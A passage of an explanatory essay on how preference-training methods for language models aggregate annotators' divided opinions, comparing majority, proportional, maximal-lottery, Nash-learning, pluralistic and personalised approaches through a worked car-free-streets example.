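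Portioning is the closer model for a policy that answers repeatedly. If 10,000 people ask the car-free question, the proportional policy answers A about 4,500 times, and the count falls within 100 of that about 95% of the time. The mix of answers is almost fixed even though each answer is random. This also weakens Brandt's objection that proportional lotteries can impose an outcome most people oppose. He points out that they cannot do so when the outcome is a division.

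The comparison with a shared hall is imperfect because the whole timetable affects everyone who uses the hall, while most people who ask a model about car-free streets see only one answer. Portioning therefore suits people's interests in the overall mix of answers, such as preventing a single view from dominating what millions of readers are told, much better than it suits the interests of a person who asks once.

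Random dictatorship also handles near-duplicates well, which is an advantage when the alternatives are pieces of text. Near-duplicates of a response can shift Borda scores, but Brandt lists random dictatorship among the rules that such clones do not affect. If the developer splits A into two wordings that every annotator ranks next to each other, A's supporters divide between them, but the two wordings together still receive 45%, and the shares of B and C stay the same.

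### The proportional target for language models

AI researchers usually call this idea *distributional pluralism*, a term Sorensen and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems reflect diverse values and perspectives. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. The developer chooses the population, which might be the annotators, the users or the citizens of a country.

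Kim and colleagues state the target as an axiom that allows partial success. The probability of each response must be at least α times its first-choice share, where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. At α = 1, the policy is exactly proportional. At α = 0.5, C would have to appear at least 17.5% of the time, so the policy could answer B more often. A majority policy violates the axiom for every permitted α. Kim and colleagues also propose an algorithm that satisfies a weaker form of the axiom using only pairwise comparisons.

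Xiao and colleagues argue for matching the spread of preferences using the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a new vegan dish and a new spicy meat dish. The chain might decide differently if its customers split 90 to 10 than if they split 20 to 80, so a model that misrepresents the split could give bad advice. But the example supports reporting the split accurately more than it supports sampling answers in proportion to it. A manager who asks once and gets a randomly drawn recommendation learns almost nothing about the split. The model could state the percentages instead, and a chain with room for one dish would probably add the more popular one. Proportional sampling is clearly right when the model's task is to imitate a population, such as when a researcher uses it to simulate survey respondents.

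They also argue, as do Kim and colleagues, that when opinion is closely divided, such as 51 to 49, a tiny shift can reverse every answer. This happens when training only maximises reward, and Kim and colleagues find the same reversal in Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that aims at the maximal lottery.

Sampling error makes the problem worse. Suppose 51% of a large population prefers the first response and a developer recruits 100 annotators at random. The second response would win a majority of the sample about 38% of the time. In those cases, a majority policy would always give the less popular answer. A proportional policy would typically differ from the population's split by about five percentage points.

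A majority policy also does not change in response to large shifts in opinion that leave the same side ahead. Saunders describes a debate that moves opinion from 90–10 to 60–40. A majority policy would still never give the minority's answer, while a proportional policy would give it 40% of the time instead of 10%.

Defenders of majority rule have a good reply about close splits. When opinion divides 51 to 49, a small shift can flip the model's answers, but choosing the wrong side leaves only two more people in every hundred without their favourite. The argument for a proportional policy is stronger when it is about exclusion. Under a majority policy, 49% of people never get their favourite answer, and near a tie a proportional policy can include them while satisfying almost as many people overall. By the formula above, it satisfies a random person 50.02% of the time, against 51% under majority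 rule.

A small shift in opinion reverses every answer only when training has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, a 51–49 split produces the more popular response about 60% of the time. If two percent of annotators then switch preference, making the split 49–51, the rate for that response falls to about 40%. Standard training, which includes the penalty, can therefore exaggerate a small change tenfold.

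### Single answers, fringe views and lost compromises

A person who asks a question once does not see the spread of preferences. On the car-free question, a user has a 45% chance of receiving A, which 55 annotators rank last, and the answer may not indicate how many people share its view. The usual reply is that proportionality holds across many conversations. This addresses concerns about the model's total influence and partly addresses concerns about frequent users, but it fails for someone who asks a single question. Someone who asks 20 contested questions, on each of which the minority view has 35% support, would see that view about seven times and, if the draws are independent, would have about a 1 in 5,500 chance of never seeing it.

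Saunders answers a related complaint about bad luck by arguing that fairness depends on the procedure. A minority may lose several lotteries in a row, but it still has a real chance in the next one. This is a reasonable reply to voters whose ballots are entered in the lottery, but it is less convincing for a user who took no part in the annotation and only wants a good answer.

Independent draws can also make a model contradict itself, supporting wider car-free streets in one reply and opposing them in the next. Saunders discusses the same risk for laws and suggests putting connected decisions to a single vote. A developer could similarly draw one annotator's ranking for a whole conversation, which would give the user a coherent position but show even less of the spread of preferences.

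Fringe views raise a different problem. If 1% of annotators favour a hateful or reckless response, a proportional policy gives it in 1% of answers, or 10,000 times in a million conversations. Saunders's main reply is that such outcomes are wrong because they are unjust, however many people support them. Courts can strike down unjust laws under majority rule and could do the same under lottery voting. For a model, this means removing unacceptable responses before sampling.

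This reply works for responses that a developer should exclude even if most annotators wanted them. But whoever sets the filter gains a lot of power over the shares. Suppose the developer judged C unacceptable. A ballot whose first choice is excluded counts towards its next choice, so C's 35 supporters would count towards B. B would rise from 20% of answers to 55%, and A would stay at 45%. On contested questions, the decision about what is acceptable can matter more than the sampling rule.

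Saunders also suggests a threshold, such as 10% support, below which a response is never given. This keeps out eccentric views without anyone judging their content, but it also excludes harmless minority views. It also brings back a smaller version of the jump at 51%, since a response with 9% support never appears, while one with 11% support appears in about 11% of answers.

The proportional policy is hardest to defend against the objection that it neglects compromises. First-choice shares ignore everything lower on a ballot, so B appears least often although no annotator ranks it last. Gibbard's second corollary shows that, with at least three alternatives, a strategy-proof rule that never selects a lottery when everyone would prefer another must be an ordinary dictatorship, in which the same voter always decides. Random dictatorship therefore sometimes selects a lottery that every voter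 would exchange for another.

The car-free example can be such a case. Suppose each annotator values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. A's supporters would rather have B every time than the proportional mix if they value B above about 0.56, and C's supporters would if they value it above about 0.44. B's supporters always prefer B. If A's and C's supporters all value B at 0.7, all 100 annotators are better off with the majority policy.

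Saunders agrees that lottery voting gives groups less reason to compromise, but argues that some compromises please nobody, as when a project receives too little money to succeed. If the exemptions in B would leave the streets neither free of cars nor easy to drive through, the supporters of A and C might value B at only 0.2, and both groups would prefer the proportional mix. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a developer who has only rankings cannot tell which case applies.

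## The case for giving the most-preferred response

Someone who asks a model about car-free streets usually reads one answer. A supporter of the majority policy can argue that the developer should make that answer as good as possible, and that the annotators' comparisons are the best evidence of which answer is good. On this view, giving B only a fifth of the time looks strange, because most annotators prefer B to either alternative.

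Suppose each annotator compares B with an answer drawn from the proportional policy, and a draw of B counts as a tie.

| Answer drawn | How often | Annotators who prefer B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 55% | 24.75% |
| B | 20% | 50% (tie) | 10.00% |
| C | 35% | 65% | 22.75% |
| Total | 100% | | 57.50% |

The *win rate* of one policy over another is the chance that a random annotator prefers its response. By this measure, always giving B beats the proportional policy by 57.5% to 42.5%. It also beats every other policy, since B wins a majority against every other response a policy might produce.

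Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that win rate, or a rescaled version of it, is the only evaluation that meets two requirements. First, when the prompt and both responses are fixed, a model must score higher if more people prefer its response. Second, a mixture of policies must score the weighted average of their scores, so a policy that answers A half the time and C half the time scores the average of always answering A and always answering C.

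Supporters of proportional answers would reject the second requirement. They think a mix of A and C can be better than either alone because it leaves fewer people out. The theorem therefore supports the majority policy only if each answer matters by itself, as it does for someone who asks once.

Win rate also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. B would still win 57.5% of the comparisons even if the supporters of A and C valued B so little that all 80 of them preferred the proportional mix.

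### From two responses to many

The classic argument for majority rule is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. It covers rules that take votes on two options and declare either a winner or a tie. May set four conditions:

- The rule gives a result however people vote.
- It treats voters alike, so exchanging two people's ballots changes nothing.
- It treats the options alike, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
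- It responds to support. If an option is tied or ahead and a voter moves towards it, that option wins.

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Because the rule treats voters alike, only the totals matter. If the totals are equal, switching every voter's side leaves them unchanged, so the result must be a tie. One more supporter for either side then breaks the tie. A 55–45 result can be reached from a 45–45 tie with ten voters undecided, by adding those ten to the winning side one at a time.

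A developer who counts some annotators twice breaks the second condition, and one who requires 60% support to replace a default answer breaks the third. But the theorem does not rule out the proportional policy, because May considered only rules that name a winner or a tie. A proportional policy also treats all annotators equally and all responses equally, and it gives a response more often with each extra supporter. May's theorem is a good reason to use majority rule if the model must settle on one answer, but it does not show that the model should. That requires a separate argument, such as one based on what a single user needs.

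With three or more responses, the natural extension is to apply majority rule to each pair. If the model answers A, 55 annotators would rather have B, and if it answers C, 65 would. Only B leaves no majority wanting a particular replacement. A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it always selects such a response when one exists. (Condorcet also argued that majorities tend to be right, but that argument needs a question with a correct answer.)

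### Majority support or broad acceptability

"The most-preferred response" can also mean the one with the highest Borda score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the majority's first choice and beats each rival 3–2. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option. Red scores seven (five over green and two over blue), blue scores six and green two, so red wins the Borda count.

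The case for red is that nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last. But the other three rank blue first, and blue's supporters can add that red wins only because green is on the list. Without green, blue beats red 3–2, although nobody's preference between the two has changed.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this in a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons for each set of preferences. When the only options were red and blue, standard training with a reward model produced a policy that answered blue almost every time. Adding green as a third option switched the policy's answer to red. A policy trained with a method designed to follow majorities answered blue in both cases. The experiment confirms the mechanism for one-word answers, but it does not measure how often such reversals occur in longer ones.

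Win rate depends on the opponent, so it does not determine which response is best. Against an opponent drawn evenly from the other two colours, red wins 70% of comparisons and blue wins 60%. But blue wins 60% of comparisons against red. Zhang and Ranganath note that the best policy generally changes with the opponent, unless the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

The Condorcet winner can be as bland as critics say the Borda winner is. Suppose there were a fourth answer on car-free streets, D, which says only that the city should consult its residents, and every annotator ranked it second. D would beat A by 55 to 45, C by 65 to 35 and B by 80 to 20, so it would be both the Borda and the Condorcet winner.

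In a head-to-head majority vote, a distinctive response beats a bland one that everyone ranks second when more than half of annotators rank the distinctive one first. If first choices split three ways and none has a majority, the bland response beats each of them.

### Cycles and maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use three people to illustrate what happens when there is no Condorcet winner:

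| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | Blue | Green |
| Bob | Green | Red | Blue |
| Carla | Blue | Green | Red |

Each person has a consistent ranking, but majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red. This pattern is called a *Condorcet cycle*.

Majority rule can still guide the choice through a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that wins at least half of all comparisons against any other. Brandl and Brandt call maximal lotteries "probabilistic weak Condorcet winners" in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026).

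Finding a maximal lottery amounts to solving a game like rock-paper-scissors. Two players each pick a response, and the player whose response the majority prefers gains the margin of victory from the other. This is a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a game has a best mixed strategy, so a maximal lottery always exists. It is unique whenever the number of voters is odd.

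Germain Kreweras proposed an early version in 1965 that counted only which side won each contest. Peter Fishburn's 1984 version, now the standard one, also counts the margins. The two versions differ on the earlier cycle, in which the 35 annotators who favour C rank A second and B last, though here they do so sincerely. In a three-way cycle, Fishburn's version gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 30 points for B over C, 10 for C over A and 60 for A over B.

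| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice share | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Kreweras's version | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Fishburn's version | 30% | 10% | 60% |

Fishburn's lottery breaks even against an opponent who always plays A, because it gains 10 points 60% of the time and loses 60 points 10% of the time. It also breaks even against B and C. C appears twice as often as A, despite having fewer first choices, because the only response that beats C loses heavily to A. The proportions depend on the margins between pairs of responses, not on how many people favour each one.

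Brandl and Brandt prove that, given some technical conditions and an unlimited supply of possible alternatives, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two consistency requirements. The first is that if two groups of voters, such as the annotators at two firms, would each produce the same policy, pooling their data should produce it too. Random dictatorship, whose outcome is the proportional policy, also meets this requirement.

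The second requirement concerns clones, which are responses that are adjacent in every annotator's ranking. Adding a clone should not change the probabilities of other responses, and clones should divide their joint probability as they would if they were the only options. Random dictatorship does not always divide it this way. Suppose response A has two wordings, and A's 45 supporters all prefer the first while the other 55 annotators all prefer the second. Random dictatorship gives the first wording 45% of the time and never gives the second. If the two wordings were the only options, it would give the second 55% of the time.

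This probably does not count against the proportional policy. A's supporters could reasonably object if A's opponents chose the wording of the answer that supports A. The theorem makes a strong case for maximal lotteries only if people who reject a position should have an equal say in how the model expresses it.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2023) turned the same game into a training method. Instead of a reward model, the developer trains a *preference model*, which estimates the chance that a random person prefers one response to another. During training, the policy and a rival policy each write a response, and the policy's reward is the estimated chance that a person prefers its response. In one version, the rival is a blend of the current policy and the initial model. Training aims for a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither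 player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Munos and colleagues use win probabilities as payoffs, while Fishburn used margins. A 55% chance of winning corresponds to a margin of 10 points (55 minus 45), so the two games differ only in scale and have the same solutions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this equivalence and show that it also holds when people find two responses equally good, provided they choose at random.

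A preference model compares each pair of responses directly, so in principle its output, unlike a reward model's, does not depend on how often each response appeared in the training data. Halpern and colleagues also report that, under certain assumptions, the method has the smallest worst-case loss of welfare (distortion) of any method that uses anonymous comparisons.

A policy trained this way can give several answers, but only when majorities fail to produce a winner, so it is not a compromise with the proportional policy. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair of responses is tied, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. In a 51–49 split between two responses, the minority's answer never appears. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt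 and Seedig, 2015) contrasts this behaviour with random dictatorship, which randomises in almost every election.

When preferences among the colours formed a cycle, the policy in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment chose each colour about a third of the time, while the one trained with a reward model settled on green. Munos and colleagues argue from a similar example that the Nash solution better reflects diverse preferences. This is true of an evenly balanced cycle, but not of an ordinary disagreement with a majority on one side.

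These results assume that training has no penalty for straying from the reference model, or a vanishingly small one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that with a penalty, the game has a unique solution, called a quantal response equilibrium, which keeps some probability on inferior responses. In the original car-free example, with a reference model that gives all three responses equally often and a penalty weight β of 0.1, the equilibrium gives B 56% of the time, A 26% and C 18%. At β = 0.01, B's share is 99%. These values of β are not comparable with those for reward models, because the payoffs here are probabilities between 0 and 1. The extra variety comes from the reference model and does not reflect first-choice shares.

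### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues show that a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. In the colour cycle, red would have to score higher than blue, blue higher than green, and green higher than red, which is impossible. Even without a cycle, standard training may not find scores that match every majority. In the car-free example, such scores would put C above A, but the Bradley-Terry fit ties them.

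The practical importance of this result depends on how common cycles are. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the profiles were cyclic. They also proved that, with at least three annotators, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero, and with three annotators it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

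A cycle among poor responses does not affect the majority policy if some other response beats them all. The second result therefore matters more for this policy, because it suggests there will seldom be a single most-preferred response.

Both results assume that annotators draw their rankings independently at random. In the simplest case, called *impartial culture*, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general Luce model, each response has a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows.

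This assumption makes the second result much less worrying for majority rule. In the Luce model, the chance that a random annotator prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of both weights. A majority of the population therefore prefers the response with the largest weight to every other response, unless it ties for first place. The winner disappears because a panel of fixed size judges more and more responses of comparable quality. So the theorem mainly describes the limits of small panels rather than a lack of majority preferences among people.

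Real opinions also have more structure than random rankings. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that, apart from ties, a Condorcet winner exists if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The car-free answers run from broad expansion (A) through exemptions (B) to current access (C), and all 100 rankings fit this pattern. If the annotators line up by favourite from A to C, the two in the middle both favour B, so B is the Condorcet winner.

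Brandl, Brandt and Seedig say impartial culture is widely considered "highly unrealistic". They cite a review of 37 empirical studies published between 1955 and 2009, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox was probably not widespread. In simulations with 15 voters and a more realistic distribution of opinions, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with 50.

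For a language model, the likely frequency of cycles therefore depends on what counts as an alternative. A policy question may have only a few distinct positions, so a Condorcet winner is likely. Each position can be worded in many ways, and cycles among wordings are more likely but usually matter less. Still, although maximal lotteries handle exact clones well, Halpern and colleagues warn that near-clones can change the lottery, no matter how similar they are.

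### Conditions on the payoff

Developers never know the true preference shares, so they must rely on a preference model's estimates. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out how accurate these estimates must be in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*. They replaced the true share t in the game with a payoff Ψ(t), where Ψ is any function, and identified when the solution still respects majorities.

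Their strictest test uses the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the set's only member. In the three-colour cycle, the Smith set contains all three colours, and a fourth colour that everyone ranked last would be outside it. A method is *Smith-consistent* if it only gives responses from this set.

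| Property | Condition on the payoff |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if one exists | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) when t is above ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t is below ½ |
| Also mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner | The condition above, plus Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) |
| Smith consistency | The first condition, plus Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) |

The results assume that no pair is tied, and the last two rows also require Ψ to have no jump at ½. Ordinary win probabilities and their log-odds meet every condition. Squared win probabilities meet only the first two, so using them can produce a policy that gives responses outside the Smith set. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth payoff of this kind can guarantee a policy that matches a chosen set of probabilities, which matters for attempts to reproduce the spread of preferences.

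Condorcet consistency only requires that the estimated probability of preferring one response to another be above one half when a majority prefers it and below one half when a majority prefers the other. Smith consistency also requires the two responses' estimated probabilities to add up to one. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

They see the first condition as evidence that the approach is robust. This holds for errors about the size of a large majority, but small errors near one half can have large effects. Suppose a preference model estimates B's support against A in the car-free example at 49% instead of 55%, and gets the other contests right. A then appears to beat B, while B still beats C and C still beats A. The maximal lottery for these estimates gives A 71% of the time, B 24% and C 5%. The six-point error replaces a policy that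 always gives B with one that mostly gives A, which 55 annotators rank last.

### When the same people keep losing

The most serious fairness objection to the majority policy is Saunders's point that some minorities always lose, and maximal lotteries do not solve this problem. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig suggest that coworkers could use maximal lotteries to decide where to have lunch each day. But if three of five coworkers always prefer the same restaurant, it is the Condorcet winner and the lottery will choose it every day.

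Defenders reply that the people in the majority usually change from question to question, and Saunders agrees that majority rule is fair when they do. Suppose opinion divides 60–40 between two responses on each of ten questions, and being in the minority on one question doesn't change anyone's chance of being in the minority on another. A majority policy then gives each person their preferred response on an average of 6 questions, compared with 5.2 under a proportional policy. The chance that any given person is in the minority on all ten questions is about 1 in 9,500.

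If the same 40 people in every 100 are always in the minority, the majority policy still satisfies more preferences in total, but those 40 never get the response they prefer.

A middle position like B can reduce the problem, because a group that never got its first choice would at least avoid its last. This compromise is not possible when there are only two responses.

The reply that majorities shift from question to question is weakest when one division, such as religion or party, determines people's views on many questions and few people hold views in between. Even when majorities do shift, the reply can fail if a group wins on minor questions but loses on the few that matter most to it. It also offers little to users who ask mainly about a subject on which their group is always outnumbered, because winning on questions they never ask does not improve the answers they read.

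## The case for offering several answers or several models

Majority and proportional policies both give only one position in each reply. Some researchers reject this restriction and would instead have a model describe all three positions in one reply, let the user pick a perspective, fit a model to each user, or train a small set of reward models whose ratings differ much as the annotators' do.

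### One reply that covers every reasonable view

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model *Overton pluralistic* if it gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. Developers may also exclude answers on other grounds, such as safety.

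An Overton-pluralistic reply to the car-free question would present broad expansion, exemptions and current access, with the reasons for each. Shares of support matter only for deciding which answers to include, so the reply could stay the same if A's support fell from 45% to 35%.

Deciding which answers to include is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and keeping those above a minimum level of support. A developer who kept only answers that at least 25% of people ranked first would leave out B, the Condorcet winner. If the developer instead asked people which answers they found acceptable, and everyone accepted their first two choices, B would have 100% support, C 55% and A 45%. A 50% threshold would then leave out A, the most popular first choice.

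An Overton-pluralistic reply can also be the majority's choice. If every annotator ranked it second, behind the reply that argues for their own favourite, it would win every pairwise contest, as the answer about consulting residents did, and a majority policy would always give it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that ordinary preference training may already favour such replies to the extent that users like them. The two approaches conflict when most people prefer a particular one-sided reply.

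OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models for something similar. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly and not to push an opinion of their own. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Anthropic also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear and lets companies that build products on Claude adjust the default. Under either policy, a user who asks about car-free streets should get an account of the main positions, rather than one position chosen at random in proportion to its support.

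Sorensen and colleagues also worry about false balance, because a list of views can give a view with little support as much space as one with a lot. Stating how much support each view has would help, but they noted in 2024 that language models did this poorly.

Researchers have used different training methods to produce this kind of reply. In Modular Pluralism (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues had a base model draw on several models, each specialised for a different community, while another model merged the results into one reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover several perspectives.

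### Letting users choose, or learning what they prefer

A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies, such as a culture, a political tradition or a value. A disability group could ask it to judge the car-free proposal by its effect on people who cannot walk far. Somebody must still decide which perspectives to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a perspective defined too broadly can stereotype the people who hold it. Steering also doesn't settle how the model should answer users who specify no perspective.

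Personalisation makes the choice on the user's behalf. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* classes it as a form of steering, towards the values of one person. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give each person i a separate reward function:

r_i(y) = θ_i · ψ(y)

Here ψ(y) is a short list of numbers that describes response y, and θ_i lists how much weight person i puts on each number. The score is the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The developer learns ψ from everyone's comparisons, so each person needs to supply only enough to fit their own weights. For a new user, the developer keeps ψ fixed and estimates only that user's weights.

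If people will not provide even that much data, Park and colleagues group similar people and fit one reward model to each group. With fewer groups, each model learns from more comparisons but fits each person in its group less well. In the car-free example, the developer might put A's 45 supporters in one group and the other 55 annotators in another. The second group would get C, which 35 of them rank first and the other 20 rank second.

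With an accurate model for each person, all 100 annotators would get their first choice. A random annotator gets their first choice 36.5% of the time under the proportional policy and 20% of the time under the majority policy. The personalised models would give A to 45 people, B to 20 and C to 35, which is the same overall mix as under the proportional policy, but each answer would go only to people who already agree with it.

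The main objection to personalisation is that A's supporters would never read the case for exemptions, even if they asked because they were unsure. Under the proportional policy, they would get a different view 55% of the time. The objection is much weaker for preferences about length, tone or technical level, so a developer could personalise the style of a reply and still include every reasonable view in it. However, comparisons alone do not separate preferences about style from preferences about conclusions, because a person may prefer a reply for either reason or both.

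### A set of reward models that preserves disagreement

Personalisation requires knowing who made each comparison. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* by training a small set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the annotators. No model in the set stands for a known person or group. The developer can then use each reward model to train a separate policy. Halpern and colleagues prefer this to prompting one model to adopt different viewpoints, because there is evidence that models prompted this way often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

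Each reward model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For two responses y and z, let p̂(y, z) be the total weight of the reward models that score y above z. As before, p(y, z) is the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The set is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if

average of ( p̂(y, z) − p(y, z) )² ≤ ε

where the average covers prompts and pairs of responses drawn from the model before preference training. Only the order of the scores counts, so it makes no difference whether a reward model puts B slightly above A or far above it.

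The table below applies this definition to the car-free example, counting the three pairs equally. "B, C, A" means a reward model that scores B highest and A lowest.

| Reward models and their weights | Average squared error | Weight ranking A first | Weight ranking B first | Weight ranking C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A (100%) | 0.176 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B, C, A (58%) and A, C, B (42%) | 0.002 | 42% | 58% | 0% |
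| A, B, C (45%), C, B, A (35%) and B, C, A (20%) | 0 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| B, C, A (55%), A, C, B (35%) and A, B, C (10%) | 0 | 45% | 55% | 0% |

No single ranking has an error below 0.176. The best pair of reward models reduces this to 0.002, but one of them produces the ranking A, C, B, which none of the 100 annotators holds.

A developer could show users the replies of every policy in the set, merge those replies into one, or pick the policy that best fits a user's stated preference. The developer could also draw one policy at random according to the weights. This restores proportionality, but for whole viewpoints instead of single responses. If the set contains the annotators' own rankings, the policy that ranks A, B, C answers 45% of requests, whether about car-free streets or any other subject.

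This does not guarantee proportional responses. The set in the table's last row reproduces every pairwise share exactly, but a developer who drew from it would never give C, which 35% of annotators rank first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking annotators to rank responses or to choose the best of more than two.

They also prove that about 1/(4ε) reward models are enough, however many annotators there are. If k annotators are drawn at random and each one's reward function gets a weight of 1/k, then p̂ for any pair of responses is the result of a poll of k people. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since this is an average over all draws, at least one choice of k annotators must have an error of 1/(4k) or less. For a squared error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points, 25 reward models are enough.

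The proof shows that a good small set exists, but a developer who cannot see the annotators' reward functions cannot find it this way. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every pairwise share known, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They therefore build an approximate set one model at a time:

1. Fit a reward model to the share of annotators who preferred each response, not just to the majority's choice.
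2. For each comparison, subtract the set's current prediction from the actual share.
3. Fit another reward model to these errors, so that it concentrates on the comparisons the set predicts badly.
4. Readjust all the weights and repeat from step 2.

They tested the method on four datasets with several judgements per comparison. Human annotators provided the judgements in three of the datasets, and ten existing reward models provided them in the fourth. For each dataset, they trained eight reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On new prompts, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single ranking could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

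That benchmark is easier to beat than it may seem, because it ignores the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the car-free example misses each pairwise share by only five percentage points, a squared error of 0.0025, which is almost as low as the best pair's in the table. The benchmark is fair if β is so small that the policy nearly always gives its top-ranked response, the case that the definition of calibration approximates.

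Halpern and colleagues also found that the reward models in each set ranked new responses differently, but in their examples the models' top-ranked replies differ more in tone than in position. All five replies to a question about whether the Bible is based on facts are cautious and neutral, and they vary mainly in length and emphasis. The experiments therefore give good evidence that a few reward models can match vote shares better than one ranking can, but little evidence that the resulting policies would produce answers on opposing sides of a question like car-free streets.

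A calibrated set might include a reward model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration. A reward model counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with annotators more than twice as often as the best possible model does. In the car-free example, the ranking B, C, A disagrees with a random annotator on 42% of pairs and the reverse ranking disagrees on 58%, so no ranking would count as an outlier. The theorem offers more protection against extreme models on subjects where people mostly agree.

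One reason to keep the set small is to avoid the echo chambers that a separate model for each user might create. But a small set may not prevent them, because someone who always picks the viewpoint that favours A will still get only A.

### Who gets a place on a short list

A list of answers or models has to be short, because users will read only so much and each extra model costs money to train and run. The developer then needs a rule for choosing what to include, which again raises the question of whether to follow the majority or represent annotators' preferences proportionally.

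Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to represent many complete rankings with k rankings. They consider three kinds of pattern. If a pattern holds in at least a fraction t/k of the original rankings, it must hold in at least t of the k new ones:

- **Positional proportionality** protects a response's place among the top one, top two and so on.
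- **Pairwise proportionality** protects the preference for one response over another.
- **Proportionality for solid coalitions** protects groups that put the same set of responses at the top, in any order.

A developer can always satisfy the positional requirement and can always satisfy the solid-coalition requirement, but pairwise proportionality is sometimes impossible. The known failures look unusual. The counterexample for compressing four rankings into two uses 24 responses, and an exhaustive search found no counterexample with seven or fewer. All three requirements are compatible if preferences follow the pattern along a line that Black described, as they do in the car-free example. Five rankings are enough in that example: two of A > B > C, two of C > B > A and one of B > C > A.

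Unlike pairwise calibration, the positional requirement protects first choices. C comes first in 35 of the 100 original rankings, so it must come first in at least one of the five. But the developer needs complete rankings, which are rarely available.

In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consult simulated people when a user asks a question. They argue that on moral and political questions the main danger is a model steering users towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. In their design, *simulation-augmented generation*, the model selects a suitable population, which the user may be able to change, and asks simulations of its individual members the question. It then combines their replies into one answer and tells the user whom it consulted and how representative the answer is.

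Simulating a whole population for every question would be too slow, so *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) works out how to choose k replies that represent n people. In the basic version, each person has a budget of 1 and each reply costs n/k. People at first accept only the replies they value most, and the procedure gradually lowers this threshold. As soon as the people who accept a reply can jointly afford it, the procedure selects it and they pay for it.

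For a list of three answers on car-free streets, each place costs 33⅓. Suppose everyone assigns the same value to their first choice and the same lower value to their second. A's 45 supporters can buy a place for A, and C's 35 supporters can buy one for C, but B's 20 supporters cannot afford one. Once second choices also count, everyone accepts B, and the remaining budgets add up to exactly the price of its place.

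This form of proportionality can leave out a minority that an Overton-pluralistic reply would include. Kraiczy and colleagues give the example of a list of four replies on whether pension fund managers may consider ethical or political factors when they invest. About 80% of the simulated people agreed that they may, and the dissenters fell short of the 25% needed for one of the four places. Two rival methods selected dissenting replies, which left the majority with too few places and violated the proportionality guarantee.

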